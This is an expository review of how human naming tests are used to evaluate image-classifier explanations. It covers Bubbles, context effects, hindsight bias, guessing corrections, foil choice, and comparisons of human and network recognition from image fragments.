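*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a technique for finding the useful parts of a picture without relying on a theory of what they are, which could be wrong. It reveals random parts of the picture through small holes and records which parts lead to correct answers. In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) used it to study faces. They taught 45 students the names of ten people, each photographed with a neutral and a happy expression. One group then had to identify the person, another to say whether the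 face was male or female, and a third to say whether it was expressive.

For each trial, the software separated a photograph into six layers, from coarse shading to fine detail. It left the coarsest layer visible and covered the others with grey, apart from soft-edged holes (the "bubbles") in random places. It adjusted the number of holes to keep people at 75% correct. Each student did 1,000 trials, of which the analysis used the last 500. For every location in every layer, the researchers then calculated

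share correct = correct trials in which the location was visible ÷ all trials in which it was visible.

If a location makes no difference, its share stays near 0.75. If it is well above that, seeing the location helped.

The parts of the face that were useful depended on the question. In the finest layer, people relied on the eyes, mouth and chin to identify someone, on one eye to judge gender, and on the mouth to judge expression. They needed an average of 33 holes for identity, 20 for gender and 15 for expression. Identity had ten possible answers, which by itself makes 75% accuracy harder to reach, but gender and expression differed from each other even though both had two.

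Which parts of a photograph are essential depends on the question and on the alternatives. This matters for classifiers trained on ImageNet, which have to distinguish a Schipperke from dozens of other dog breeds. A muzzle and an ear might be enough for a person to say "dog" without including the features that distinguish a Schipperke. If the researchers accept "dog" as correct, the naming rate can be high even though the fragment doesn't show how the classifier chose between breeds.

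Bonnar and colleagues also ran the test on a program that compared the visible pixels with stored photographs. They had designed the program to favour the regions where the categories differed most. The regions it used only partly matched those the students used. People evidently do not use all the information in a picture, and a system that uses other information can still give the right answers.

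Bubbles is similar to LIME with a person in place of the classifier, and it has the same weakness with parts that help only in combination. Murray and Gold (2004) raised a related objection in an exchange with Gosselin and Schyns. They showed that a rule used to interpret Bubbles results holds for linear observers, which in effect add up the evidence from separate parts of the image, but not in general for nonlinear ones. Human vision is probably nonlinear, since removing even a thin strip can make a patch unrecognisable. A Bubbles map shows which locations tend to help, but people may not be able to name the face from those locations alone.

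### Naming an object from its background

People can sometimes name an object without seeing any of it. Oliva and Torralba point out in *The role of context in object recognition* that objects tend to occur with particular other objects and in particular places. Greene and colleagues reported in 2010 that when a grey patch covers an object in a photograph, people guess its category correctly on the first try more than 60% of the time.

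Context also helps when part of the object is visible. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* describes objects that are unrecognisable alone but easy to recognise in their usual setting. People also recognise a car on a road more easily than one on a lake.

Context can affect recognition even when it appears before the object rather than with it. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), people first saw a scene without its object and then the object without its scene. Seeing the scene for just 25 milliseconds affected recognition. For small objects, 100 milliseconds helped as much as showing the scene and object together. *Neural oscillations and top-down connectivity are modulated by object-scene congruency* showed a blank screen for one second between the two, and people still responded faster to objects they judged to match the scene.

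An explanation mask can therefore lead people to the correct name even if it shows little of the object. They may answer "aeroplane" because they see a strip of runway, whether or not the classifier relied on it. Participants get a similar cue if they see the full photograph before the test, even briefly, or another crop of the same scene.

People and networks also differ in how well they use backgrounds. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) trained some networks on pictures with the objects removed and others on the objects alone. The networks beat people by a large margin on backgrounds, while people did better on objects. A background region that is more than enough for a network to classify a picture may therefore give a participant little help in naming the object.

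### Seeing the object or working out what it must be

Someone who sees a hob and a blurred grey shape and says "kettle" may have recognised the shape, or may have inferred that it was a kettle because kettles usually stand on hobs, and the answer is the same either way. Psychologists have argued for decades about which of these explains the effect of context, and have developed some useful tests in the process.

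*Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* describes a functional isolation model, in which people process objects and scenes separately and the scene affects only the choice of answer. An early experiment by Biederman and colleagues seemed to show otherwise. They gave people the name of an object, showed them a scene, and asked whether the object was there. Hollingworth and Henderson objected that people are more inclined to say yes if the object fits the scene, even when it is absent. People did wrongly report absent objects more often when the objects fitted the scene.

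The standard way to separate ability from a readiness to say yes is the sensitivity score

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of yes answers when the object is present, F is the share when it is absent, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose people say yes to a kettle in 60% of pictures with one and 22% without, when the background is plain. In a kitchen, the figures are 90% and 60%. (The numbers are invented.) Correct detections have risen by 30 points, but d′ is about 1.03 in both cases. The kitchen has made people readier to answer "kettle" and no better at telling whether one is there.

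Biederman's team pooled the false alarms from scenes that fitted the object and scenes that did not, which made people look more sensitive than they were in the scenes that fitted. Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the study but counted the false alarms separately for each kind of scene. They also ran a version in which people saw the scene and then chose which of two objects had been in it. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, note that the later critics found the original effect hard to replicate.

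*How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* reports a study in which degraded objects in scenes produced patterns of activity in the visual cortex much like those for clearly visible objects. This suggests that context can affect how the brain processes the object itself, rather than only helping people guess what it is. However, a pattern of brain activity can't show how any particular participant arrived at an answer.

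People's answers can show whether they saw an object or inferred it from a cue, provided the two vary independently. The simplest way to do this is to remove the object and keep the cue. In one condition of *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition*, researchers cut the object out of each of 128 photographs, filled the gap with matching background and asked people which of eight categories it had belonged to. If people do as well without the object as with it, its visible parts added nothing to their answers. Another way is to show a scene that suggests the wrong object. If a toaster stands on the hob and people say "kettle", they are relying on the hob.

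Another option is to ask participants about something they can't infer from the cue. Benoni and colleagues note that people who recognise a minimal patch can also identify parts inside it, such as the tie, shirt and jacket in a small piece of a man's torso. A participant who has only inferred a kettle from the hob should have trouble pointing to the spout.

Without such variation, the number of correct names can't show whether people saw the object or inferred it from its surroundings. If every kettle in the test stands on a hob, people would answer "kettle" either way. Confidence ratings can't separate the two either. Participants in Benoni's study rated their confidence at 4.97 out of 7 when they named a patch correctly and 2.82 when they gave a false interpretation. This difference helps to identify wrong answers, but someone can be very confident that the object on a hob is a kettle without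 having made out its shape.

### Why the answer seems obvious afterwards

Anyone who already knows what a fragment shows is a poor judge of how recognisable it is. Two-tone pictures, known as Mooney images after the psychologist Craig Mooney, demonstrate this. They reduce a photograph to patches of black and white, so shadows and surfaces merge and the eyes, nose and mouth of a face may have no outlines. Many people see only blotches at first. After looking at the original photograph, they see the face immediately and usually can't go back to seeing only blotches.

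A related error of judgement is visual hindsight bias, which Harley, Carlsen and Loftus demonstrated in 2004 with blurred photographs of celebrities that gradually became clear. After identifying the faces, participants either recalled how blurred each had been when they recognised it or predicted when someone else would recognise it. They overestimated how well people can recognise a face when they don't yet know whose it is, and instructions to avoid the bias did not reduce it.

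Researchers who develop an explanation method are in the same position as those participants. They know the photograph and the label, so they see the dog in a mask that contains a scrap of fur and half an ear. Readers of a paper are in that position too if the paper prints the original photograph next to the mask. Neither group can tell whether a newcomer would recognise the object from the mask, so the test needs people who haven't seen the photograph or the label.

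The order of a study matters for the same reason. In the pilot, people named the objects before they saw the original photographs, so the photographs could not have affected the naming rates. But they gave their trust ratings afterwards, when every cut-out may have looked clearer than it had at first. Similarly, the MorphoSHAP participants' choice of the best heatmap can't show which one would have been the most informative to someone who did not know the answer.

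Participants can also carry knowledge from one trial to the next. The experiment in *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition* avoided this by splitting its photographs into halves. Each participant saw degraded objects in their scenes from one half and clear, isolated objects from the other, so nobody could recognise a blurred car by remembering the sharp version. A naming test that compares several explanation methods needs the same precaution, because a participant who has named a dog from one method's mask will recognise it much more easily in another method's mask of the same photograph.

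## How much does a short list of possible answers help?

A participant who can't make out the object in a fragment may still give the right answer. Some tests supply a list of answers, as the MorphoSHAP study did with its four classes. Even without a list, participants have some idea of what a researcher is likely to show. The response set is the answers offered, or those the participant believes possible, and a foil is a wrong answer offered beside the right one. If the response set is short and the foils look nothing like the object, a correct answer is weak evidence of what the participant saw.

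### Correcting for lucky guesses

The guess rate is the expected share of correct answers from people who did not recognise the object. If they pick at random from N answers, the guess rate is g = 1/N, which is 50% for two answers, 25% for four and 0.1% for the 1,000 labels in ImageNet.

A standard formula removes these lucky hits from a score. Suppose people recognise a share k of the items and pick at random on the rest. Their score is

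p = k + (1 − k)g,

and solving for k gives

k = (p − g)/(1 − g).

After correcting for guessing among four options, a score of 25% becomes zero and a score of 70% becomes 60%. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by 1 − g, where g is the probability of guessing correctly. If people get 70 out of 100 independent answers right, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points before the correction. Afterwards, it is 6.1 points with four options and 9.2 with two.

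The formula assumes that everyone who fails to recognise the object guesses. If participants can answer "Not sure", some of them will, and the formula then subtracts lucky guesses that nobody made. A more serious problem is that it also assumes people who don't recognise the object know nothing about it.

Suppose someone taking a four-option test recognises 40% of the fragments. On the other 60% she can't identify the object, but she sees enough to rule out two of the four options, and she guesses between the remaining two. Her score is

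0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70.

The standard correction gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, which is still too high. Excluding two options has raised her guess rate from 25% to 50%, and with g = 0.50 the formula gives the right answer, 0.40. But the score doesn't reveal how many options she excluded. The same 70% is compatible with several levels of recognition:

| Options left when she fails to recognise the object | Share recognised, given a score of 70% |
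|---|---|
| 4 | 60% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 2 | 40% |

The share could even be zero. Someone who rules out all three foils on 40% of the items, and two foils on the rest, also scores 70%.

Exclusion uses something visible in the fragment, so it isn't blind guessing. But a colour or texture may be enough, depending on which foils the researcher chose. Exclusion can therefore change the ranking of explanation methods, even when they are all tested with the same options. A method that tends to reveal large areas of plain colour will do well against foils of other colours, even if people recognise fewer objects from its masks. The standard correction can't undo this, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

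### The same fragment with different foils

Bayes' rule gives a more general account of how the response set affects an answer. For a fragment F and a response set R, the probability that the object is i is

P(i | F) = P(i) × P(F | i) ÷ Σ P(j) × P(F | j), summing over every answer j in R.

Here P(i) is the probability of answer i before the participant saw the fragment, and P(F | i) is the probability that a fragment of object i would look like this one. The sum covers only the answers in the response set, so taking an answer off the list makes the others more probable, although the fragment is the same.

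Take a fragment that shows a curved piece of grey metal. Suppose that 8% of kettle fragments look like this, 6% of saucepan fragments, 6% of teapot fragments and 4% of toaster fragments, but only 0.2% of bus fragments and 0.1% each of Labrador and banana fragments. (These figures are invented.) If all the answers on the list were equally probable beforehand, the probability of "kettle" is

- 0.08/0.084, or 95%, when the foils are a bus, a Labrador and a banana;
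- 0.08/0.24, or 33%, when the foils are a saucepan, a teapot and a toaster.

Both tests have four options and a nominal guess rate of 25%, but a researcher could report that nearly everyone named the kettle if the foils were easy, or that the fragment barely helped if they were hard.

We can also compare tests by how much information a correct answer requires. Choosing reliably among N equally likely answers takes log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Four options take 2 bits and 1,000 labels take about 10. If half the answers on each list are metal objects, a fragment that reveals only that the object is metal supplies one bit. That leaves two of the four options but 500 of the 1,000 labels.

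A participant needs about a fifth as much information to choose from four options as to pick one label from 1,000. A correct choice from the short list therefore can't show that the fragment contains enough information to identify the classifier's label among all 1,000.

### Hearing words in noise

The classic measurements of how much a short list helps come from research on hearing. Miller (1951) describes an experiment by Miller, Heise and Lichten in which listeners tried to identify one-syllable words heard against background noise. The words came from a vocabulary of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 256 words, or from an unrestricted set of roughly 1,000. With the restricted vocabularies, the listeners knew which words could occur.

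Listeners needed louder speech to reach the same accuracy when the vocabulary was larger. Boothroyd and Nittrouer (1988), in *Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition*, give the levels at which listeners recognised half the words, after correction for random guessing. The speech could be 14 decibels weaker than the noise when there were two possible words, but only 4 decibels weaker when there were 256. That 10-decibel difference means that listeners choosing between two words could tolerate ten times as much noise power, about 25 times the power of the speech rather than 2.5 times.

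The correction assumes that listeners either recognised a word or picked at random. If they did, it would remove the whole benefit of a short list, and the two levels would be the same. These figures already include the correction, yet the levels still differ tenfold. This is evidence against the assumption, and it suggests that listeners often heard part of a word and used it to decide among the possible answers. Boothroyd and Nittrouer note that more effective guessing alone has not explained the size of such effects. They consider Donald Broadbent's 1967 proposal more successful. He suggested that listeners accept a word on weaker evidence if it was more probable beforehand.

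Miller used an illustration to show how partial hearing helps. With 25 consonants and 20 vowels, English allows 25 × 20 × 25 = 12,500 consonant-vowel-consonant syllables, of which about 2,000 are words. A listener who misses the last consonant of a nonsense syllable has a 1 in 25 chance of guessing it. If the listener knows the syllable is a word, the chance rises to about 1 in 4, because most consonants would not complete a word. Miller added that real listeners do more than guess.

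The choice of material mattered as much as the length of the list. With the same equipment and listeners, nonsense syllables had to be 17 decibels louder than spoken digits for people to get half of them right. According to Miller, scores under identical acoustic conditions could be as low as 5% or as high as 95%, depending on the test material. Miller's explanation is that the words that might have occurred matter, as well as the word that was actually spoken.

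Meyer and Bilger (1997) point out in *Effect of Set Size and Method on Speech Reception Thresholds in Noise* that a fixed percentage of correct answers is a problematic standard when the number of possible words varies. A score of 50% is what guessing would produce with two possible words, but 128 times what guessing would produce with 256. The same problem applies to studies of explanations. An 80% naming rate with five broad categories is not equivalent to an 80% rate in free naming, and readers need to know which answers participants could have given to interpret either figure properly.

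### Correct answers with nothing to see

Foils inflate scores, and so does people's tendency to favour some answers over others. Wheeler (1970), in *Processes in Word Recognition*, recounts a long dispute that began when Howes and Solomon showed in 1951 that people need less time to recognise common words than rare ones. One explanation is that the visual system handles common words more easily. Another is that people who catch only a glimpse tend to answer with a common word, and so are right more often when the word is common.

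Goldiamond and Hawkins (1958), in *Vexierversuch*, found that "recognition" still varied with the logarithm of a word's frequency even when they showed no words. There was nothing to perceive, so the pattern had to come from the answers people tended to give.

A small example shows how this can happen. A researcher has an answer sheet on which "kettle" and "samovar" are each correct equally often, but shows people blank cards. They say "kettle" 20% of the time and "samovar" 1% of the time. Their answers don't depend on the sheet, so they score about 20% on the kettle trials and 1% on the samovar trials, as if kettles were easier to see. When people have favourite answers, the guess rate for the whole test is

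g = Σ qᵢ × rᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of trials on which answer i is correct and rᵢ is the share of uninformed answers that name it. If all N answers are correct equally often and people answer only from the list, this comes to 1/N. The average can hide large differences between items, however. A test with only a few objects, such as Schuessler and Weiß's pilot with seven, could have a high or low guess rate depending on whether they happened to be things that people readily think of.

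Goldiamond and Hawkins's result shows that response habits can produce the same pattern that would appear if common words were easier to see. Common words may still be easier to see, but we can't tell from the pattern alone.

### Two answers that both fit

In 1969, Reicher published a way to keep people from working out an answer from its context. As Wheeler describes it, people saw a four-letter word such as WORD for a fraction of a second. A masking pattern and two letters, D and K, then replaced the word, and people had to say which letter had been in the last position. Someone who had seen only the first three letters could not work out the fourth, because WORD and WORK are both words. On other trials, people saw a single letter or a meaningless string of four letters.

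People did about 8% better with words than with single letters or meaningless strings. They didn't know in advance which position Reicher would test, and the other letters fitted both answers, so they couldn't have gained this advantage by guessing the tested letter from the rest of the word.

Someone who saw EAD but missed the first letter might still choose whichever of READ and HEAD is more common. Wheeler therefore tested both words with the same pair of letters, so that a preference for READ would help when READ was shown and hurt when HEAD was shown. The experiment used 48 sets of five words, such as READ with HEAD, ROAD, REND and REAL, so every letter in the main word had an alternative that also made a word. People still did 10% better with words than with single letters.

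Research on words suggests that free answers are not safer than a choice of two, even though the guess rate is much lower. Jordan, Akkaya and colleagues (2024) report in *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research* that Johnston compared the two methods in 1978 and found that the advantage of words over single letters and meaningless strings was considerably larger when people reported the letter freely than when they chose between two that fitted. In free report, people can use their knowledge of English to fill in a missing letter in a word, but not to identify a letter on its own. With two fitting answers, the guess rate is high but known, and the context can't raise it.

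Limiting the number of options doesn't by itself stop people from inferring the answer from context. Jordan and colleagues criticise several recent studies that claimed to use Reicher's method but left out the matched pair. In one, researchers marked a letter in an Arabic word and asked participants to report it, so they could infer the letter from the rest of the word.

The same reasoning applies to a picture in which part of a kettle is visible on a hob. If the options are "kettle" and "banana", the participant can choose correctly from the hob alone. If they are "kettle" and "saucepan", the participant has to use the visible part of the object, because both belong on a hob.

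Reicher also found that people did about 8% worse when they heard the two possible letters before each trial than when the letters appeared only afterwards. They chose between the same two answers in both cases, so the difference came from knowing them beforehand. A short list helps people decide, but knowing it in advance may not help them see better.

### Testing the same image fragments with easy and hard foils

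Müller and colleagues tested image explanations in roughly the way Reicher tested words. They used the same fragments in two experiments, first with a mixture of easy and hard foils and then with only hard ones.

Their 60 photographs showed lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, with ten of each. They made four masks per photograph, each blacking out all but 5% of it. One mask showed the regions that Grad-CAM chose to explain the decision of a ResNet-152 trained on photographs of places, and another showed the regions that XRAI chose for the same network. XRAI scores individual pixels by blending the photograph with a black or white image and tracking the effect on the network's output, then combines the scores over patches. The other two masks came from 25 people in an earlier study. One showed the areas they had looked at longest while classifying the photograph,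 and the other showed the areas they had most often outlined as relevant.

Each experiment had 24 participants, and nobody took part in both. Participants saw a class name and then judged whether a fragment matched it. The name was right in half the trials, so the guess rate was 50% even though there were six classes.

In Experiment 1, the wrong names came from any of the other five classes, so people could work by exclusion. Someone who didn't recognize a dark square as a computer monitor in an office might still see that it wasn't part of a desert. Müller and colleagues found that people did very well on the mismatched trials whatever the mask, so little could be learned about the masks from those trials. In Experiment 2, the wrong name was always the most similar class. A lighthouse could appear only after "lighthouse" or "windmill", an office only after "office" or "dining room", and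 a desert only after "desert" or "wheat field".

In a third experiment, 32 people who had just finished one of the first two saw each fragment next to its correct name and rated how well it depicted the category, from 1 to 10. The table gives the error rates and average ratings.

| Source of the visible region | Errors, any foil | Errors, similar foils only | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 6.0% | 7.7% | 7.9 |
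| People's drawings | 7.1% | 7.8% | 7.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.5% | 12.0% | 7.0 |
| XRAI | 13.2% | 14.4% | 6.3 |

The average error rate across the four masks rose from about 9.0% in Experiment 1 to 10.5% in Experiment 2. The rise would be much larger for a participant who could tell only whether a fragment comes from a room, an open landscape or a scene with a tower-like building, and who pressed "match" whenever the name was of the right type. In Experiment 1, only one of the five wrong names is of the right type, so this participant would answer every matching trial and four out of five mismatching trials correctly. The error rate would be 10%, close to that of the real participants. In Experiment 2, every wrong name is of the right type, so the same participant would get all the mismatching trials wrong and have an error rate of 50%.

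People could have succeeded in Experiment 1 by recognising only the general type of scene, but Experiment 2 rules this out as the main source of their success. When someone relied on the general type, their chance of an error should have been 0.4 higher in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1. A rise of 1.5 percentage points therefore implies that people relied on it in about 4% of trials, or about 6% for Grad-CAM. These estimates are rough because different people took part in each experiment. One participant in Experiment 1 also had error rates of 40–45% on rooms with three of the masks, and without this person the rise would be slightly larger.

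People could still rule out answers in finer ways. A patch of yellow stalks is enough to reject "desert", and with only two classes of each type, someone who rejects one has nearly identified the other. People also saw every photograph four times, once with each mask, so they could have recognised a scene from an earlier block. Müller and colleagues used all 24 orders of the masks, which spreads this benefit evenly across the masks but doesn't remove it.

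The harder foils changed the comparison between methods more than the overall error rate. For lighthouses and windmills in Experiment 1, people made 11.9% errors with Grad-CAM and 9.2% with XRAI, which was not a significant difference. In Experiment 2, the difference was significant, at 15.0% and 7.5%. Grad-CAM often showed the base of the building and its surroundings, which is enough to reject "office" but may not distinguish a lighthouse from a windmill. The easier foils had obscured the difference between methods, and the standard correction for guessing could not have revealed it because the guess rate was 50% in both experiments.

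For rooms, the ranking of the methods reversed. When the foils were similar, people answered wrongly 16.2% of the time with XRAI and 6.0% with Grad-CAM. XRAI tended to select chair seats, table legs and windows, which are found in both offices and dining rooms, while Grad-CAM tended to select the dishes on the table.

The ratings followed a similar pattern, but people could do well with fragments that were rated poorly. XRAI's fragments of rooms received an average rating of only 4.5 out of 10, although participants in Experiment 2 had judged them correctly 83.8% of the time. Hindsight can't explain the low ratings, since it should have raised them. People don't need a good picture of either room to choose between the two.

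Müller and colleagues then gave the same fragments to the ResNet-152, with the hidden areas in black. The results for lighthouses and windmills are below.

| Source of the visible region | Average score for the right label | Right label among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 0.047 | 35% |
| People's drawings | 0.238 | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 30% |
| XRAI | 0.161 | 50% |

The right label was never among the network's top five for offices and dining rooms with any mask. For deserts and wheat fields, it made the top five at most 15% of the time. People, by contrast, judged 84% to 94% of the room fragments correctly in Experiment 2.

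That contrast exaggerates the gap, because the network had a much harder task. It divided its score among 365 labels (a choice of about 8.5 bits), while people answered a yes-or-no question. The network might have scored "office" above "dining room" on most of the office fragments and still ranked dozens of other labels above both. Comparing only those two scores would have made its task similar to the participants'. The black filler may also have reduced the network's performance more than people's.

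Comparing masks within the network's results is fairer, because the list of labels was always the same. For lighthouses and windmills, the network did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM, as people did. It did better with the regions that people had drawn than with those meant to explain its own decisions. It did far worse with the gaze regions than with the drawn ones, although people found the two about equally easy. Müller and colleagues suggest that the small, scattered blobs in the gaze masks hindered the network but not the participants. With only 20 photographs of each type, a few unusual ones could have affected these averages considerably.

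### Answering without a list

When people name the object in their own words, they have no list to choose from, but they still expect some answers more than others. Boothroyd and Nittrouer extrapolate from the experiment by Miller, Heise and Lichten that identifying a spoken word without a list is about as hard as choosing from 30,000 words. That corresponds to about 15 bits and a guess rate close to zero if people draw on all 30,000 words equally, which in practice they don't.

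Boothroyd and Nittrouer's experiment shows how much a general expectation can help. They asked 32 people to write down syllables they heard in noise, and told them before each list whether it contained real words or nonsense. When the peaks of the speech were as loud as the noise, people got 31% of the nonsense syllables right and 58% of the words. Knowing that the answer was a word ruled out most of the alternatives, even though nobody gave them a list of possible answers.

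They also found a simple formula for the benefit of context:

p_c = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k,

where p_i is the chance of recognising something without context, p_c is the chance with it, and k measures how much the context helps. If k is 1, context makes no difference. They estimated k at about 1.3 for speech sounds within words and 2.7 for words within sentences. So if listeners can recognise 40% of words without context, the formula predicts about 75% in sentences. The formula describes speech, and the values for pictures could be quite different, but an object's usual surroundings may play a similar part to the rest of a sentence.

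Expectations can also develop during a test. Hay (1963) describes an experiment in which the words on each list were similar in length and frequency. One list had common four-letter words, and another had very rare seven-letter words. People improved with practice, most of all on the longest and rarest words. Their last wrong answers before recognising each word suggest that they improved because they increasingly guessed words about as common or rare as those on the list.

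A participant who has just named a mug and a stapler will start to expect small objects from an office. Suppose she has 20 such objects in mind and considers them equally likely. If the next object is one of them, she has a 5% chance of naming it without looking. If she can see that it is round and white, and only three of the 20 are, her chance rises to 33%, which is higher than the nominal 25% guess rate of a four-option test.

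The scoring rule can raise the guess rate further. If 12% of the photographs in a test show dogs and the researcher accepts "dog" for any breed, a participant who answers "dog" for every unclear fragment will get 12% of them right, assuming dogs are as common among those fragments as in the whole test. If a fragment shows fur and half of the furry animals in the test are dogs, "dog" has a 50% chance of being right. That is the guess rate of a test with two options, even though the participant answered freely and saw nothing that distinguishes a dog from a cat.

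## Do people and classifiers need the same parts of an image?

Ruling out guesswork can show that people recognised an object in a fragment, but not that the fragment was useful to the classifier. Any mask has four possible outcomes, shown here with the kettle photograph and invented scores.

| | The model still gives the label | The model no longer gives the label |
|---|---|---|
| People can name the object | Spout and handle (0.91) | Lid and body (0.10) |
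| People can't name the object | Fifty scattered pixels (0.95) | A patch of bare wall (0.01) |

Some masks belong in the top-right or bottom-left cell, which makes naming a less reliable stand-in for sufficiency. Dabkowski and Gal's small piece of a seal was enough for a classifier, though they doubted that a person would recognise it. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, people did well with fragments of offices and dining rooms for which the network's top five labels never included the right one.

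### Pixels that are enough for one network

The most extreme results come from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They mainly studied three convolutional networks typical of the mid-2010s on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as ships and birds.

They ranked the pixels of each photograph by how long they remained visible during backward selection, the pixel-hiding search from Carter's 2018 paper. They kept the top 5%, about 51 pixels, and replaced the rest with the average value across the dataset. The search used the network's confidence in its own predicted label and did not use the true label. The table shows how accurately each network classified the resulting images.

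| Network | Whole photographs | 5% from backward selection | 5% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the whole photographs.

Four people then classified 100 photographs that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They saw 5% of each photograph's pixels, then 30%, then 50%, and chose from the ten classes each time. With 5% visible, they were right 19.2% of the time, which falls to about 10% after correcting for guessing among ten classes. Carter and colleagues suspect that even this success came from colour, since blue pixels suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. Accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with 50%, compared with roughly 94% for whole photographs.

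People had difficulty partly because scattered pixels preserve few edges and the photographs were already tiny. The study didn't show people randomly chosen pixels, so it can't establish whether the selected ones were unusually hard to interpret. It does establish that a network can classify an image from a region that is nearly useless to a person.

Other networks did little better than people, however. One ResNet18 classified the pixels it had chosen with 94.8% accuracy. On the same pixels, a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random starting point, reached 25.8%, a ResNet20 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. After the correction for guessing, the figures for these three other networks are 18%, 21% and 19%. The comparison with people is rough, because they saw only 100 photographs, with pixels chosen by all three kinds of network, but the widest gap was still between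 the network that chose the pixels and the people and other networks.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks classified new photographs from their selected pixels about as accurately as ordinary networks classify whole photographs, even when a network of a different design had selected the pixels. The researchers conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset. However, a ResNet20 trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet18 reached 94.9% accuracy, more than a ResNet20 achieves with whole photographs. The pixels can't contain more of the object than the photograph does, so their positions probably carried some information about the ResNet18's answer.

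On ImageNet, backward selection one pixel at a time would take about four billion runs of the network for one picture. The team therefore hid 100 pixels at a time, using the gradient to estimate how hiding each pixel would change the confidence. With 10% of the pixels, accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 73.9% for Inception v3, but from 76.1% to 45.1% for a ResNet50. The sufficient regions often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were pixels of sky. The team did not test people on these regions.

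Carter and colleagues use these results to argue against judging explanations by how sensible they look. If a model can assign the right label from pixels that mean nothing to people, it may rely on those pixels alone. A faithful explanation would then have to show those pixels and would look like nonsense. A method that favours sensible-looking regions would mislead users into thinking the model works as intended. By the same reasoning, people would fail to name the object from the faithful explanation but might be able to name it from the misleading one.

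The argument's weak point is that pixels can be enough for a classifier's decision without being the ones it relies on. Which pixels were found also depended on details of the search. ResNet20's pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the picture, and the team traced this to how the software chose between equally dispensable pixels. When it chose at random, the cluster moved towards the centre. A faithful explanation could look like nonsense, but we can't conclude that these pixels are the faithful explanation.

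### Why it matters who chose the fragment

When Ullman's team trimmed the smallest crops that people could recognise, the recognition rate fell by 0.71 for people and by 0.14 for computer models. The team took this as a sign that people use features that the models lack.

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues objected that people had chosen the crops, so they repeated the search using a network, BagNet-33, to choose them. BagNet-33 can handle very small crops because it bases its decisions on small patches. A crop passed if the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5, and the software always continued with the best of the reduced versions. On the pictures that Ullman's team had used, the last step lowered the network's probability by 0.99 on average. For a pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999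 to 0.0002.

A search for a minimal crop stops just before the observer used in the search fails, so one more cut produces a large drop in that observer's recognition. Another observer may have failed several cuts earlier or may still be several cuts from failing, so one more cut usually changes little for them. Funke and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix that found the reverse of Ullman's result. On crops selected by a machine, the drop was moderately large for a network and small for people.

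The figure of 0.99 describes one network's confidence, whereas 0.71 is a difference in the share of people who recognize the object, and people don't all fail at the same cut. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that networks are more sensitive than people. But the experiment removes the reason for thinking that only human recognition collapses suddenly. People and networks differ instead in which small crops they can use.

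The same problem affects newer work. Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, tested more than 3,000 people to find the smallest crops of 36 kitchen videos in which viewers could recognise actions such as pouring or cutting. When the crops were made any smaller, people's recognition dropped sharply, while a video model's declined gradually. People's responses had determined the crops, so we should expect a gradual decline from any other observer. The analysis of the crops' content is more informative, because it showed that people depended on hands and the objects they were handling, while the model depended more on the surroundings. The model also sometimes became more confident as the crop shrank.

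A naming test of a machine's explanation has the reverse selection problem, because the network determines the fragment and people have to name the object from it. To find out whether people and the network need the same parts, researchers would have to show people the network's fragments and also run the network on fragments that people chose.

### Naming objects from a network's choices

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, tested how well people could name objects from image segments ranked by people or by networks. They divided 300 ImageNet photographs, from 50 familiar classes, into 50 segments each. Five crowd workers saw each photograph with its label and clicked on the segments that helped them identify the object, most important first. The researchers merged the workers' choices into a single ranking. They obtained three more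 rankings by applying SHAP to three networks. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a network's score among the segments.

Other workers then uncovered the segments one at a time, in one of the four orders, and typed up to three guesses after each. Those who needed the fewest segments earned a small bonus. The last column of the table gives the share of each network's top five segments that the first group of workers had also chosen. The lower figure is for difficult photographs and the higher for easy ones, except for VGG19, where the two hardly differ.

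| Source of the ranking | Photographs recognised within five segments | Top five also chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 62 | 81–87% |
| People | 33 | – |
| Inception-V3 | 21 | 83–89% |
| VGG19 | 16 | 43–44% |

People recognised almost twice as many objects with Inception-ResNet-V2's ranking as with one made by other people. The other two networks' rankings did worse than the human ranking, so the study doesn't show that machine rankings are generally better. Agreement with the human ranking didn't predict how many objects people could name. Inception-V3's ranking matched it slightly more closely than Inception-ResNet-V2's did, but people recognised only a third as many objects from Inception-V3's top segments.

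Zhang and colleagues suggest that people use more context than they realise. For a kimono, the workers chose parts of the garment, while the networks also picked out the faces and hands of the women wearing it. Hindsight bias may have contributed too, since the workers who made the ranking knew the label.

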